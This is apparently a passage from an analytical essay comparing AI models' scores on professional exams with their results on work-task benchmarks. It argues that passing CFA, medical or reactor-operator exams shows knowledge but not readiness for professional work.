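| Model | Japanese exams, closed-book | Japanese exams, with tools and web | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | 96.4% | – | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 97.3% | 42.6% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 92.9% | 43.4% | – |
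| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1% | 91.5% | 36.1% | – |

GPT-6 Astra beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by ten points on the closed-book exams but passed one fewer of the 122 work tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the exams but only 6.5 points behind on the work tasks. Exam scores with tools match the work results more closely, which makes sense because the work tasks also allow tools. However, four models are too few to prove much, and each ran in different software.

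A study with more models would be more useful if they were all of about the same age and price, because those are the ones a buyer has to choose between. Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 would show a strong correlation between almost any two tests.

### What a pass implies for professional work

Some researchers treat exam results as evidence that a model is ready for deployment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 1,560 multiple-choice questions from CFA mock exams. They call the exam an "ideal proxy" for performance in important financial decisions and say it gives "direct insights into LLM readiness for deployment". They argue that its questions combine calculation, judgement and ethics in long cases, and that its three levels follow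 a career from junior analyst to portfolio manager.

This is a reasonable argument for preferring the CFA exam to simpler tests of financial language, such as labelling news as good or bad, but it does not establish that a model is ready for professional work. Yao and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, although half of Level III consists of essays. They also mention that candidates need three years of professional experience to earn the title, so CFA Institute does not treat the exam as sufficient even for people.

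Others say that exams mainly test knowledge found in textbooks and statutes. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* says written exams cover only a narrow part of medical competence. Doctors must also take a patient's history, do a physical examination, explain what is uncertain and make decisions with incomplete information. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in companies, objects that exams score isolated answers and don't show whether an agent can carry out a task or be relied on.

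The Spanish study modestly supports this view. An LLM judge classified 59% of GPT-5.2's explanations for correct answers as recall of facts and 35% as clinical reasoning. In medicine, however, it classified 62% as clinical reasoning. No clinician checked the labels, which describe what the model wrote rather than how it reached the answer.

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* notes that hospitals rarely used the models despite their exam results. It cites a review that found only four published studies of language models in actual clinical use, and an analysis of 1,016 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, none of which used a language model as of 2024. This is weak evidence about the models' ability, because regulators and hospitals may hold back over liability or cost, and the figures are old for a fast-moving field.

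Results from work tasks suggest that the models lack a kind of knowledge that few exams test. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The model often wrote its own script where a professional would have used the standard program for the job. People learn from colleagues how to interpret such tasks and which tools to use.

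Work benchmarks also have validity problems. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent gets complete instructions once and then works alone, whereas an employee asks questions, receives feedback and must know the company's policies. They expect progress on these benchmarks to track how useful AI systems are as assistants, but even top scores would not show that a system can replace a whole job. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with other people, a large part of lawyers' and doctors' work.

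Exams can still serve as a minimum requirement. A model that cannot give the correct tax rates cannot be trusted with a tax return, however well it handles spreadsheets, so an employer can learn more from a fail than from a pass. The employer should test the model with the sources it will have at work, since these can raise a weak score substantially, as web access did for GLM 5.3 Flash on the Japanese exams.

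Exams also separate weaker and cheaper models, which still score well below the maximum. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tested an open model with 31 billion parameters, small enough to run on one workstation, on 14 editions of the American exam for nuclear reactor operators. Its base score was 51.94%. The study suggests that the web contains far less text about operating reactors than about law or medicine. On such an exam, a higher score still reflects a real gain in knowledge, which matters to a plant or hospital that cannot send its data to an outside company. But a higher score does not guarantee sound judgement. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* found that when open models of this size correctly answered questions on Spain's medical exam, they rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason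 in 13% to 38% of cases.
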